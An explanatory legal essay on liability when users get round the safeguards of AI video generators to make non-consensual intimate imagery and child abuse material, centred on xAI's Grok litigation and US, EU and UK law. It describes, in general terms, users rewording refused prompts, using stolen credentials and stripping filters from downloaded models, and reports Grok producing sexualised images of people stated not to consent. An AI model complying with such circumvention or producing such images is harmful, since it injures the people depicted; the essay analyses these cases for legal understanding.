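# Legal liability when users get around the safeguards of AI video generators

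## The people involved, the safeguards and the kinds of liability

AI video generators turn a written description, a photograph or both into video. The companies that run them forbid some uses and build in safeguards, meaning any measures that refuse, filter, block or trace prohibited requests and outputs. Some users try to circumvent these safeguards, often to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCII is sexual or nude images or video of an identifiable person, made or shared without consent. CSAM is sexual images or video of minors, and many laws define it to include generated images and video. A common form of both is nudification, which makes a real person appear undressed.

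*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, found that the use of AI to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is well documented, though systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited. Courts and legislatures in the United States, the European Union and Britain are now working out who is legally responsible for it.

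### The parties

The user asks for the video, and the developer builds the generator. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, calls a developer that places a system on the market a "provider". It calls a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer", unless the use is a personal non-professional activity. An advertising agency that makes commercials with a generator is a deployer. Someone who makes a sexual video of a neighbour for private reasons usually is not, so the Act's duties on deployers do not apply to that person, and other laws have to address the conduct. The platform is the service on which the user posts or shares the finished video. The person depicted in the video may never have used the generator or the platform.

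One company can hold two of these roles. Grok, a chatbot that also generates images and video, comes from xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. According to the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) in a suit over Grok, xAI bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025 for about $33 billion in shares, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI in February 2026. The business has since changed its name twice, to SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI. X, the AI laboratory and Grok now belong to that one structure, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*. Most of the lawsuits still use the name xAI.

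The overlap between developer and platform matters because a developer can usually argue that it only made a tool, and a platform can usually argue that it only hosted what someone else made. With Grok, one corporate group made the tool and hosted the images, and Grok's own account on X posted many of them. The companies in the group are still legally separate, which is why Baltimore sued four of them.

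### Safeguards and why some requests get through

A developer can keep sexual and abusive material out of the training data, which makes the model less likely to produce it, and can train the model to refuse requests for it. Before release, the developer can also hire outsiders to attack the system and report what they find, which is known in the industry as red teaming.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document for the company's image generator, describes further safeguards that apply when a user submits a request. First, a language model checks the request and refuses it if it violates the company's policy. A second model then examines the text together with any uploaded photograph, and examines the finished picture before the user sees it. It can stop the process at either point.

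Filters have more to check in video. For the video generator Sora 2, OpenAI scanned the request, the frames and a transcript of the sound, according to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). It also blocked videos of real people unless those people had opted in through a feature for sharing their likeness. Sora is no longer available. The last day of its website and app was 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

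Other safeguards apply to the user's account. A service can set stricter limits for users who seem to be under 18, require payment (which makes anonymity harder) and suspend people who keep trying to get around its safeguards. A developer can also attach a record of origin to the file, or embed an invisible watermark in the picture, so that investigators can later tell which generator produced it. Finally, companies in the United States report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police.

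Developers stack these measures because each one fails some of the time. A diagram in an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) shows them as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover. Some requests still get past every measure. OpenAI tested two versions of ChatGPT Images 2.5 with requests it had written to provoke sexual images that violate its policy, and 0.52% produced such an image on one version and 1.04% on the other. The rate for the previous generator was 2.07%, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

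A 0.52% failure rate is negligible for a single attempt, but it does not establish whether a service can withstand a persistent user. If every attempt had an independent 0.52% chance of success, a user who made 100 attempts would have about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9948¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since reworded requests resemble one another and a suspension can cut the series short, so the figure is only an illustration.

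Stricter filters would catch more prohibited videos but also block more harmless ones. In OpenAI's tests of Sora 2, the safeguards caught 98.4% of sexual videos that used a person's likeness and blocked 2.4% of the harmless videos in the same category. Filters also cannot detect everything that makes a video unlawful, because a classifier can recognise nudity but cannot determine whether the person consented.

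### One example in four versions

Take an invented example. A user obtains a sexual video of a real person, who has not consented, and posts it on a platform. The user could have obtained it in any of these ways:

- Case A: the service complies with a plain request.
- Case B: the service refuses repeatedly, and the user rewords the request until it complies.
- Case C: the user enters the service through stolen credentials.
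- Case D: the user downloads a model and removes its filters.

In each version the person may be an adult or a child. If the person is an adult, liability depends largely on consent and, under some laws, on whether the user published the video. If the person is a child, consent is no defence, and many laws punish making or merely possessing the material.

Case A involves no circumvention, because no safeguard blocked the user. Case B is harder to judge. The refusals suggest that the developer tried to prevent misuse and that the user knew the request was forbidden. They also leave a record that a plaintiff can use to ask why the developer still let the user reach the same generator on the tenth attempt. The facts that xAI alleges against Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man it sued in July 2026, fit Case B. According to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*,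 the company argues that Grok tried not to comply and a determined user defeated it.

Case C also involves the owner of the stolen account, who may be innocent even though the account checks will point to them. In case D, the developer may never learn that anything happened. A downloaded model does not include the filters that run on a company's servers, and the company sees no requests and has no account to suspend. *Blame the User, Not the Bot*, from the newsletter Deepfake Watch, describes an investigation that traced a nudification trade built partly on such models, whose software reappears after each takedown.

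### Kinds of liability

A public prosecutor normally brings a criminal case, and a conviction can mean prison. The prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused did the prohibited act and had the required state of mind, or scienter, such as knowledge or intent. Laws differ on which acts they prohibit. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish NCII, including generated images. British law also covers acts before publication. The UK Government's *Oral statement to Parliament*, given by a minister in January 2026, describes an offence of creating such images or requesting their creation. On that wording, the user in case B could commit the offence even if the service refuses the request.

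Tort is the law of civil wrongs. The person depicted sues, usually for money and often for a court order as well. She must show that her case is more likely true than not, a lower bar than in a criminal trial. She might claim that a developer was negligent, which requires proof that the company owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her harm. She might instead claim that the generator is a defective product. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* explains that she must then prove that the design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in her injury, with the jury weighing the product's usefulness against its dangers. Some product claims rest on strict liability, which needs no proof of fault or knowledge.

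A developer will naturally argue that the user caused the harm. The strength of that defense depends on two concepts. Foreseeable misuse is use that goes against the maker's instructions but that the maker should expect, and a company may have to design for it. A superseding cause is a later act by someone else that legally ends the first party's responsibility for the harm. In cases B, C and D, the dispute is largely over which of the two describes the user's conduct.

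Contract liability comes from the terms of service. The company sues the user and must prove that the user agreed to the terms, broke them and caused it loss. xAI brought this kind of claim against Harwood, who separately faces criminal charges. A contract binds only those who entered into it, so a developer's terms cannot ordinarily take away the claims of a stranger whose photograph someone else uploaded. If the person depicted has an account, however, the company can invoke the terms against her. When Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator, sued xAI in New York over sexual images of herself, xAI sued her in Texas. Baldocchi reports that xAI alleged she had broken X's user agreement by filing in New York.

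Regulatory penalties are fines and orders that a public body seeks for breach of a statute. The body must prove the breach, usually to the civil standard, but often does not have to show that anyone was injured or that the breach was intentional. In its suit under a consumer-protection ordinance, Baltimore alleges that X and xAI told the public they prohibited NCII and CSAM while Grok was producing both. The city seeks a penalty for each violation. Virginia and Oregon sued on similar grounds in November 2026. Other statutes apply to the tool itself. Minnesota has banned nudification services since 1 August 2026, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

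Immunity is a defence that the defendant raises. The most important one in the United States is Section 230, a statute that shields online services from liability for content provided by others. The service must show that the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the content, and that the content came from someone else. An ordinary platform can often meet the second condition easily because its users write the posts. But a generator makes the video itself at a user's request, so it is far from obvious whose content the video is. Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges.

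### How Grok brought the question to court

xAI had offered sexual content for some months before the scandal. It launched the image and video tool Grok Imagine on 4 August 2025 with a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity. On 29 December, by Deepfake Watch's account, it switched on one-click editing of photographs on X. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed for a woman who alleges that Grok undressed her, instead has image editing open to all X users from 24 December. Whichever date is right, use exploded after Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before. It posted more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found, and a large share of them were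 sexual.

On 3 January 2026, Musk responded that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload ...". X's safety team repeated this the same day and extended it to people "using or prompting" Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). The legal theory behind the comparison is that prompting is the same kind of act as uploading, which would put Grok's maker in the position of a host that merely stores the finished content that users upload.

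X introduced the restrictions in steps. On 8 January it limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also said, in a statement quoted by DW, that it would use location to block users from generating such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". These limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual content in private. In early February Reuters reporters got sexualised images out of Grok even after warning it that the people shown did not consent, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

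That last finding affects which of the four cases the episode resembles. Also on 14 January, Musk had said that Grok refuses illegal requests and blamed any failures on "adversarial hacking" of prompts, which is case B. A request in which the user says the subject has not consented is much closer to case A. Baltimore likewise alleges that Grok undressed people "with minimal prompting".

Officials wanted both users and the company held responsible. The British minister told Parliament that platforms must be held accountable alongside individuals. In the United States, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January. They wanted it to make Grok incapable of producing NCII and CSAM and to act against the users who had generated them, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026).

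By then St. Clair and the class-action plaintiff had sued, and Baltimore followed in March. In July xAI itself sued Harwood. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reported that the complaint opens with Musk's January post and calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". The company made a similar argument in London, where the Labour MP Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of her. Its defence, dated 29 October, argued among other things that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato replied that the company had built the model, rewritten users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controls.

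## The user who makes the video

In each of the four cases, the user asked for the video and posted it. The generator only produced what he requested, so he is the principal offender, whatever a court later decides about the companies. If the video shows a child, making or keeping it can be a crime even if he never shares it, whereas most American laws on videos of adults apply only once he shares the video or threatens to.

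### Videos of children

Three sections of the federal criminal code matter most. Section 2256(8), in *Definitions for chapter*, defines child pornography, the older term that the statutes still use for CSAM. The definition covers images whose production involved a real minor, computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, and images created or modified so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A minor is identifiable if their face or another distinguishing feature is recognisable, and the prosecutor does not have to prove who the minor is.

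Section 2252A of the U.S. Code punishes people who send, receive, distribute or possess child pornography. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, puts the minimum sentence for distribution or receipt at five years and the maximum for simple possession at ten. A user who makes and keeps such a video possesses it, so he can be guilty without showing it to anyone.

Section 1466A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute, receive or possess an obscene depiction of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, even if the minor does not exist. Under the Supreme Court's test, material is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

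Congress needed the obscenity route because of *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. In 1996 it had banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. On 16 April 2002 the Supreme Court held the ban unconstitutional to the extent that it covered pictures made without actual minors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography*. Earlier rulings had allowed states to ban CSAM even when it was not obscene, because making it abuses a child and circulating it prolongs the harm. The Court found that this reasoning did not extend to pictures that involved no child. Congress responded in 2003 by enacting section 1466A and replacing "appears to be" with the narrower "indistinguishable".

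*Ashcroft* offers little help to a user who starts with a photograph of a real child. Nobody in that case challenged the ban on altered images of real children, and the Court remarked that such images "implicate the interests of real children". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later upheld a conviction for images of that kind in *United States v. Mecham* (2020). Section 2252A likewise lets a defendant escape some charges by proving that the production involved no actual minor, but not if the image shows an identifiable minor. Louk's statement that these statutes apply whether or not the images depict actual children is therefore too broad.

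### Private possession and the Anderegg case

The constitutional question is harder when the child is invented. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, installed the downloadable image model Stable Diffusion on his laptop and modified it to make sexual images. They say he generated hundreds of images of children who do not exist and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the messages in October 2023. A grand jury charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three.

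The government appealed, and the Seventh Circuit ruled against it on 25 August 2026 in *United States v. Anderegg*. The court relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for having obscene films at home. The Supreme Court made an exception for CSAM in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) to protect the children in the pictures, but the government conceded that it could not link Anderegg's images to any actual child.

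The government gave other reasons for an exception. It argued that offenders can use invented images to groom children and that looking at them may make abuse seem normal. It also argued that a ban would shrink the market for real material and spare prosecutors from having to prove that a realistic image shows a real child. The Seventh Circuit answered that the Supreme Court had already rejected all these arguments in *Ashcroft*. The Supreme Court had left room for proof of a much stronger connection between invented images and abuse, but the government had mostly repeated its old arguments. The Seventh Circuit judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

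The ruling protects only possession at home of obscene images that involve no actual child, and it binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It gives no right to send or receive the images. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge by a man whom a jury had convicted of receiving obscene anime images. The court reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children are real or fictional. The two results are compatible because Seaton's conviction under section 1466A was for receipt, while Anderegg's appeal concerned only possession.

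The production charge is harder to resolve. A person who generates an image at home produces it and possesses it at almost the same time. If the government may punish production, the right to possess gives little protection to someone who makes his own material, because he still faces the heavier penalty for producing it. If it may not, *Stanley* would protect far more than the possession of a few reels of film. The Seventh Circuit did not have to decide this question, because the government had appealed only the dismissal of the possession charge.

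Two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for guidance. In their concurrence, they pointed to an argument that the government had not made. Researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators, and if demand for generated images increases demand for real ones as training material, the reasoning in *Osborne* might apply after all. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

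State prosecutions raise the same issue. Wisconsin has its own law on AI-generated child pornography, and a defence lawyer with a client charged in a similar case told the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) that such cases often have essentially no victim, which he suggested might conflict with a defendant's right to confront an accuser. That argument looks weak, since the right applies to witnesses who give evidence, and murder trials go ahead without the victim. His other argument, based on *Ashcroft*, is stronger if the images are not obscene and show no real child.

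### Videos of adults

The federal crime of publishing NCII comes from the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which also makes platforms remove such material on request. The Act's term for a realistic generated image or video is "digital forgery". If the person depicted is an adult, the prosecutor must prove that:

- the video is intimate, shows an identifiable person and would look authentic to a reasonable viewer;
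- the accused knowingly published it through an online service;
- the person did not consent to its publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- it does not depict a matter of public concern; and
- the accused meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

The maximum sentence is two years. Consent to the making of a video does not establish consent to its publication.

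These elements leave gaps. "Intimate" means, roughly, nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so many of the Grok pictures that put women in bikinis would fall outside the Act. An obvious fake would also fall outside it, although Louk notes that even a noticeably fake image can damage a person's health and reputation. The Act also does not define "publish", so it is arguable whether sending a private message to one recipient counts.

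When the person depicted is a minor, the maximum sentence is three years, and the prosecutor must show that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone sexually. The offence excludes anything that already counts as child pornography or falls under section 1466A. It therefore mainly covers nude images that are not sexually explicit in the legal sense, which a nudification tool could easily produce.

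Threatening to publish a digital forgery in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress is a separate offence, punishable by up to 18 months in prison if the forgery depicts an adult and 30 months if it depicts a minor. The wording does not seem to require that the video already exist. But the Act does not punish someone who makes a sexual video of an adult without publishing it or threatening to.

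James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 AI models on his phone. He harassed at least six women with real and generated nude images and sent sexual videos of one of them to her co-workers. He also used the faces of boys from his community to make sexual videos.

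404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that a court later sentenced Strahler to 15 years. The sentence is weak evidence of how courts will punish publication alone, because the Act's maximum is two or three years, while producing obscene images of children carries between five and twenty. Strahler's harassment also ran from December 2024 to June 2025, and the Act became law only on 19 May 2025, so it could apply to no more than the last few weeks.

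### State and European laws on making without sharing

According to Louk, all fifty states have some law against NCII, and at least 45 have extended theirs to deepfakes. These laws differ on whether it is a crime to make a deepfake and keep it private. Texas makes it a crime to knowingly produce or distribute a sexual deepfake without the consent of the person it appears to show. On that wording, a user can commit the crime without sending the video to anyone. New York's offence requires the accused to disseminate or publish the image with intent to harm the person's emotional, financial or physical welfare, so a user who only keeps the video on his own computer does not commit it.

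California also allows the person depicted to sue. Louk describes a statute that covers anyone who creates sexual material and intentionally discloses it when they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person depicted did not consent. Damages can reach $150,000. This knowledge requirement is easier to prove than New York's intent to harm, but the claim also depends on disclosure.

The European Union's position is close to New York's. Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires member states to punish anyone who produces or alters material so that a person appears to engage in sexually explicit activities, and then makes it accessible to the public without consent. The conduct must be likely to cause serious harm. States must also punish threats to do this in order to coerce someone. They have until 14 June 2027 to put the Directive into national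 law. It sets a minimum, so they may also punish private creation, as Britain, which is outside the Union, has done.

The case for punishing creation is that the person depicted loses control over her sexual image as soon as the video exists, and that publishing it takes one click and can make the loss permanent. Punishing creation also lets the police act before publication. The case against is that it extends criminal law to what people do alone, which was the concern in *Stanley*, and that the police could seldom discover the offence without searching private devices. *Anderegg* does not settle the question for videos of real adults, because the protection it recognised depended on the images showing no real person.

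### Circumvention as evidence of intent

None of the offences described so far requires proof that the user got around a safeguard. A person who publishes NCII is equally guilty under the TAKE IT DOWN Act whether the generator produced the video on the first attempt or the tenth. But circumvention helps to prove the state of mind that these laws require.

The log in case B shows six refusals, each followed by a new version of the same sexual request, so the user kept going after a warning. If he claims that he wanted an ordinary video and the generator added the nudity, the log makes that very hard to believe. A generator can add nudity that nobody asked for, and a single request might have left real doubt. The prosecution in Anderegg's case also relies on the prompts that he allegedly wrote and refined.

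The log is weaker evidence of the other elements of an offence. A user who gets a refusal learns that the service prohibits the request, but not that the result would be a crime. Filters also block some harmless work. A director who rewords a blocked request for a scene with a consenting actor has tried to get past a safeguard, but her persistence is not evidence of a sexual offence. Persistence also doesn't show that a user meant to publish the video, or to harm anyone by publishing it. Prosecutors need other evidence of that intent, such as the user's messages.

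### Whether a blocked request is an attempt

If the safeguards work, the user has only tried to make a video. Federal law has no general offence of attempt, so an attempt is a crime only where a statute makes it one. Sections 2252A and 1466A both punish attempts. The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes neither attempts nor the creation of a video, so a blocked request for a sexual video of an adult is not an offence under it.

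For a video of a child, the prosecutor would have to prove that the user intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step towards it. Submitting a request would likely count as such a step, because the user has nothing left to do and would get the video if the filter failed. The filter's success should not be a defense. Justia's *U.S. 7th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* describe a man who asked an undercover agent for sexual images of a child and tried to open links that supposedly led to them. Neither the child nor the images existed, but a grand jury still indicted him for attempted crimes.

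A blocked prompt is weaker evidence than months of conversation with an agent. The prompt may be one ambiguous sentence, and there is no finished video to show what the user had in mind. Under section 1466A, the prosecutor would also have to show that the user was trying to produce something obscene. Repeated rewording of the prompt may be the best evidence of what the user wanted, so it matters more here than after a completed offence. Neither Anderegg's case nor Strahler's tested this, because both involved finished images.

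State law can go further for deepfakes of adults. Texas has a general attempt statute, so a prosecutor there could argue that a blocked request was an attempt to produce a deepfake. In New York, that argument fails unless the user was also trying to disseminate the result. The British offence of requesting an image doesn't require a prosecutor to argue attempt, because the request itself is the crime.

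### The four cases

The user posts the video in all four cases, and how he got around the safeguards makes little difference to the main charge. If the person depicted is an adult, he faces a charge under the TAKE IT DOWN Act for publishing it and, in most states, a state charge. If the person is a real child and the video is sexually explicit, he faces charges under section 2252A for possessing and distributing it, and under section 1466A if it is obscene. He cannot rely on *Anderegg*, because the child is real and he shared the video.

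The evidence differs much more between the cases. In case A the user can say that the service gave him what he asked for and that he assumed it was legal. Ignorance of the law is ordinarily no defence, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies if publishing the video caused harm, even if he intended none. In case B the prosecutor has the log of refusals. In case C the log identifies the owner of the stolen account, so the prosecutor must first prove who was using it. Stealing the credentials may be a separate crime.

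Case D leaves no log with any company. The evidence is on the user's own computer, and the police need a reason to search it. Anderegg's case resembles case D, except that the children were invented. In his case, the reason came from the messages on Instagram.

A user who makes a video of an adult but never posts it commits no crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act or in New York, but can commit one in Texas. Making a sexually explicit video of a real child is a federal crime even if the user never posts it.

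### The limits of relying on users

A law against the user works only if the user can be identified. Louk reports that users typically hide behind virtual private networks or disposable accounts, and that it is exceptionally hard to identify both the person who wrote the prompt and the service that made the image. Strahler was easier to catch than most because he telephoned his victims, left voicemails and targeted people he knew. Local police received the first reports. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reported his guilty plea and experts' warnings that such cases are getting harder to prosecute.

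The number of potential offenders also makes enforcement difficult. Louk cites an estimate that nudification sites had 24 million visitors in September 2023. The Justice Department believed that Strahler's conviction in April 2026 was the first under the federal Act. The department has also seized domain names, including CFAKE.com, which published sexual forgeries of women. A seizure can take down thousands of images without identifying any uploader, but the uploaders can still post elsewhere.

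Some offenders are abroad, where their conduct may not be a crime and an American prosecutor needs another government's help. Others are children. In one survey, 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone at their school during the 2023–24 school year, and classmates probably made many of them. Federal CSAM law makes no exception for a 15-year-old who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate, but the five-year minimum sentence was clearly not meant for him, and a juvenile court would usually seek something milder.

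The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a convicted publisher to pay restitution, and a plaintiff in California can win damages, but neither is worth much if the user is in prison and has no savings. A victim who wants compensation, or who wants the generator changed so that the next user can't do the same, therefore has a practical reason to sue a company instead.

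## Breaking the terms of service and bypassing access controls

A user who gets around a generator's safeguards may be liable to the developer as well as to the person shown in the video. That person's claim is about the video itself, so how the user obtained it makes little difference. The developer's claim is that the user broke a contract or accessed a computer system without permission, and it could sue on either ground even if nobody else ever saw the video.

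### xAI's suits against two of its users

xAI sued Terry Harwood in a federal court in Texas on 14 July 2026, five months after police in South Carolina arrested him on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The complaint alleges that he uploaded non-sexual photographs of adults and minors to Grok and tried to turn them into explicit deepfakes, according to Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*. It also accuses him of opening several accounts under false identities and writing misleading prompts. In a passage that The Next Web quotes, xAI says Grok refused and Harwood "repeatedly submitted further prompts, with alterations".

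The claims rest on xAI's terms of service and acceptable use policy, which forbid undressing real people and sexualising children. xAI wants the court to declare that Harwood broke the terms (Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*). It also wants unspecified damages and an order permanently barring him from Grok. The company can close his accounts without a court order, but a judge could punish him for contempt if he broke such an order by returning under another name.

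The complaint describes the suit as part of a wider enforcement effort. xAI says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, though several reports may concern one user, and arrests can come months later. The totals also don't show how useful each report was. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) covers a suit against xAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. One plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images of her. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, she says xAI reported only the original, innocent photograph. She also says xAI did not respond when police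 asked for the generated images and the internet address that would have helped identify him.

xAI's second suit, in August 2026, is against Russell Bloodworth, a photographer in Bentonville, Arkansas. Police accuse him of using Grok to make explicit images from photographs of his child clients, and xAI argues that he is responsible for the result, according to Schonauer (2026), in *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok*. OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026) describes this too as a suit over the terms of service. Bloodworth faces more than 200 criminal counts and has pleaded not guilty, according to ThreatCluster's *Photographer Charged with Creating Deepfake Child Porn in Arkansas* (2026).

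The families had sued first. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1619* (2026) lists a 23 July announcement of the first family's suit against xAI, and by mid-August Potts Law Firm (2026), which represents the families, had filed a fourth suit. Neither of xAI's own suits appears to have produced a ruling yet.

### What xAI could win

Contract damages compensate for loss, and xAI's loss is hard to identify. The complaint against Harwood refers to "significant legal risk and reputational damage". American courts seldom award contract damages for harm to reputation, and the risk of a lawsuit is not yet a loss.

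The indemnity clause may be worth more to the company. A user promises to cover xAI's costs, including lawyers' fees, if someone else brings a claim connected with his use of the service. Techdirt saw no sign that Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI, so the clause had no claims to cover when the company filed. In Bloodworth's case, the families' claims already exist.

Even if valid, the indemnity clause only changes who finally pays, and it may not cover the claims that matter most. If Texas law governs it, xAI cannot make a user pay for the company's own negligence unless a specific and conspicuous contract term requires it. The Texas Supreme Court set those requirements in *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987) and *Dresser Industries v. Page Petroleum* (1993). xAI calls its clause "clear and conspicuous", but the wording in the complaint never mentions negligence by xAI. If a family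 proves that Grok was negligently designed, xAI may therefore be unable to make the user pay.

A reader commenting on Techdirt's article suspected that xAI hoped Harwood would not respond, so that it could win by default. In *Nishimatsu Construction v. Houston National Bank* (1975), the federal appeals court that covers Texas held that a defendant who defaults admits the facts alleged but not the legal conclusions. The judge would still have to decide whether those facts justify a judgment. But because nobody would have contested the clause, other courts would have little reason to follow the ruling.

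### Stolen credentials and computer-misuse law

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. It accused the group of stealing API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to a service. Microsoft alleged that the group used the keys to reach the DALL-E image generator on its Azure cloud service and make harmful images, including NCII of celebrities, as Tech Brew noted in comparing the case with Harwood's. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

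One of its main claims was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the principal federal law against hacking. The Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, to obtain information. Violating the Act can be a crime, and a company can also sue if its losses reach $5,000 within a year.

Case C fits this law well. The user logs in with someone else's credentials, without permission from the account's owner or the developer. The wrong is the unauthorised entry, so it doesn't matter whether he then asks for a sexual video or a cartoon of a dog.

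The user in case B has his own account and is allowed to type requests into it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason for the search was improper. The Court described the test as whether the gates to a part of the system are up or down. It was also concerned that a broader reading would turn ordinary breaches of computer-use policies into crimes.

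A developer could argue that a filter is also a gate and that the user obtained a video he was not entitled to have. This argument is weak because the video does not exist until the generator makes it, so the filter does not guard a stored file. The user was also free to use the function that makes the video. However, the Court left open whether a contract alone can close a gate, so case B is not completely settled.

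Harwood's alleged false identities could bring his conduct closer to case C. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act, but it found Power Ventures liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. If xAI banned Harwood and he came back under another name, xAI would have a similar argument. But Tech Brew saw no evidence that he hacked Grok, and the claims the press has reported are contractual.

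### Anti-circumvention copyright law

Microsoft also relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was mainly thinking of locks on films, music and software. The law is attractive to developers because a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of loss.

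In case C, the copyrighted work would be the generator's software, and the login would be the measure that controls access to it. Courts disagree about whether using someone else's valid password circumvents a login. A New York court held that it does not in *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems* (2004), reasoning that the person uses the login as designed, but without permission. A California court disagreed in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010). The developer would also have to show that sending requests to a remote server counts as accessing the software, since the user never sees or copies the code.

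Section 1201 fits case B less well. The user already has the same access to the software as an ordinary customer, and the filter only controls what the software produces. The resulting video is also unlikely to be the protected work, because American copyright requires a human author and the developer did not create the video.

### Whether the user alone is responsible

xAI's suits against users also support its position in the suits against it. If the user broke the company's rules, the company can argue, then he alone should answer for the result. The argument has five steps:

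1. The developer's terms forbade the video.
2. The user accepted those terms.
3. He knew he was breaking them.
4. Without his request there would have been no video.
5. A person who causes harm by breaking a developer's rules is the only one responsible for it.

xAI's terms plainly forbid the images that Harwood and Bloodworth allegedly made. The company also cited its ban on nudification when it challenged Minnesota's law, Fortune (2026) reported. But a written ban is not a safeguard unless something enforces it. Techdirt also points out that Musk himself promoted the trend of putting people in bikinis with Grok. A user who did the same to a stranger could say that the company's conduct contradicted its terms. That excuse would not help anyone accused of making CSAM.

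xAI cannot as easily assume that users accepted its terms. American courts generally enforce online terms only if the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user did something to show agreement. According to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*, a federal judge in California found in August 2026 that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give such notice, so xAI could not rely on a clause requiring the user to sue in Texas.

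Judge Noël Wise reached a similar result on 22 October in *Rose v. X.AI*, a dispute over automatic subscription renewals. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reported that she refused to send the case to private arbitration because the page where Devin Rose created his account in March 2025 did not make the terms conspicuous enough.

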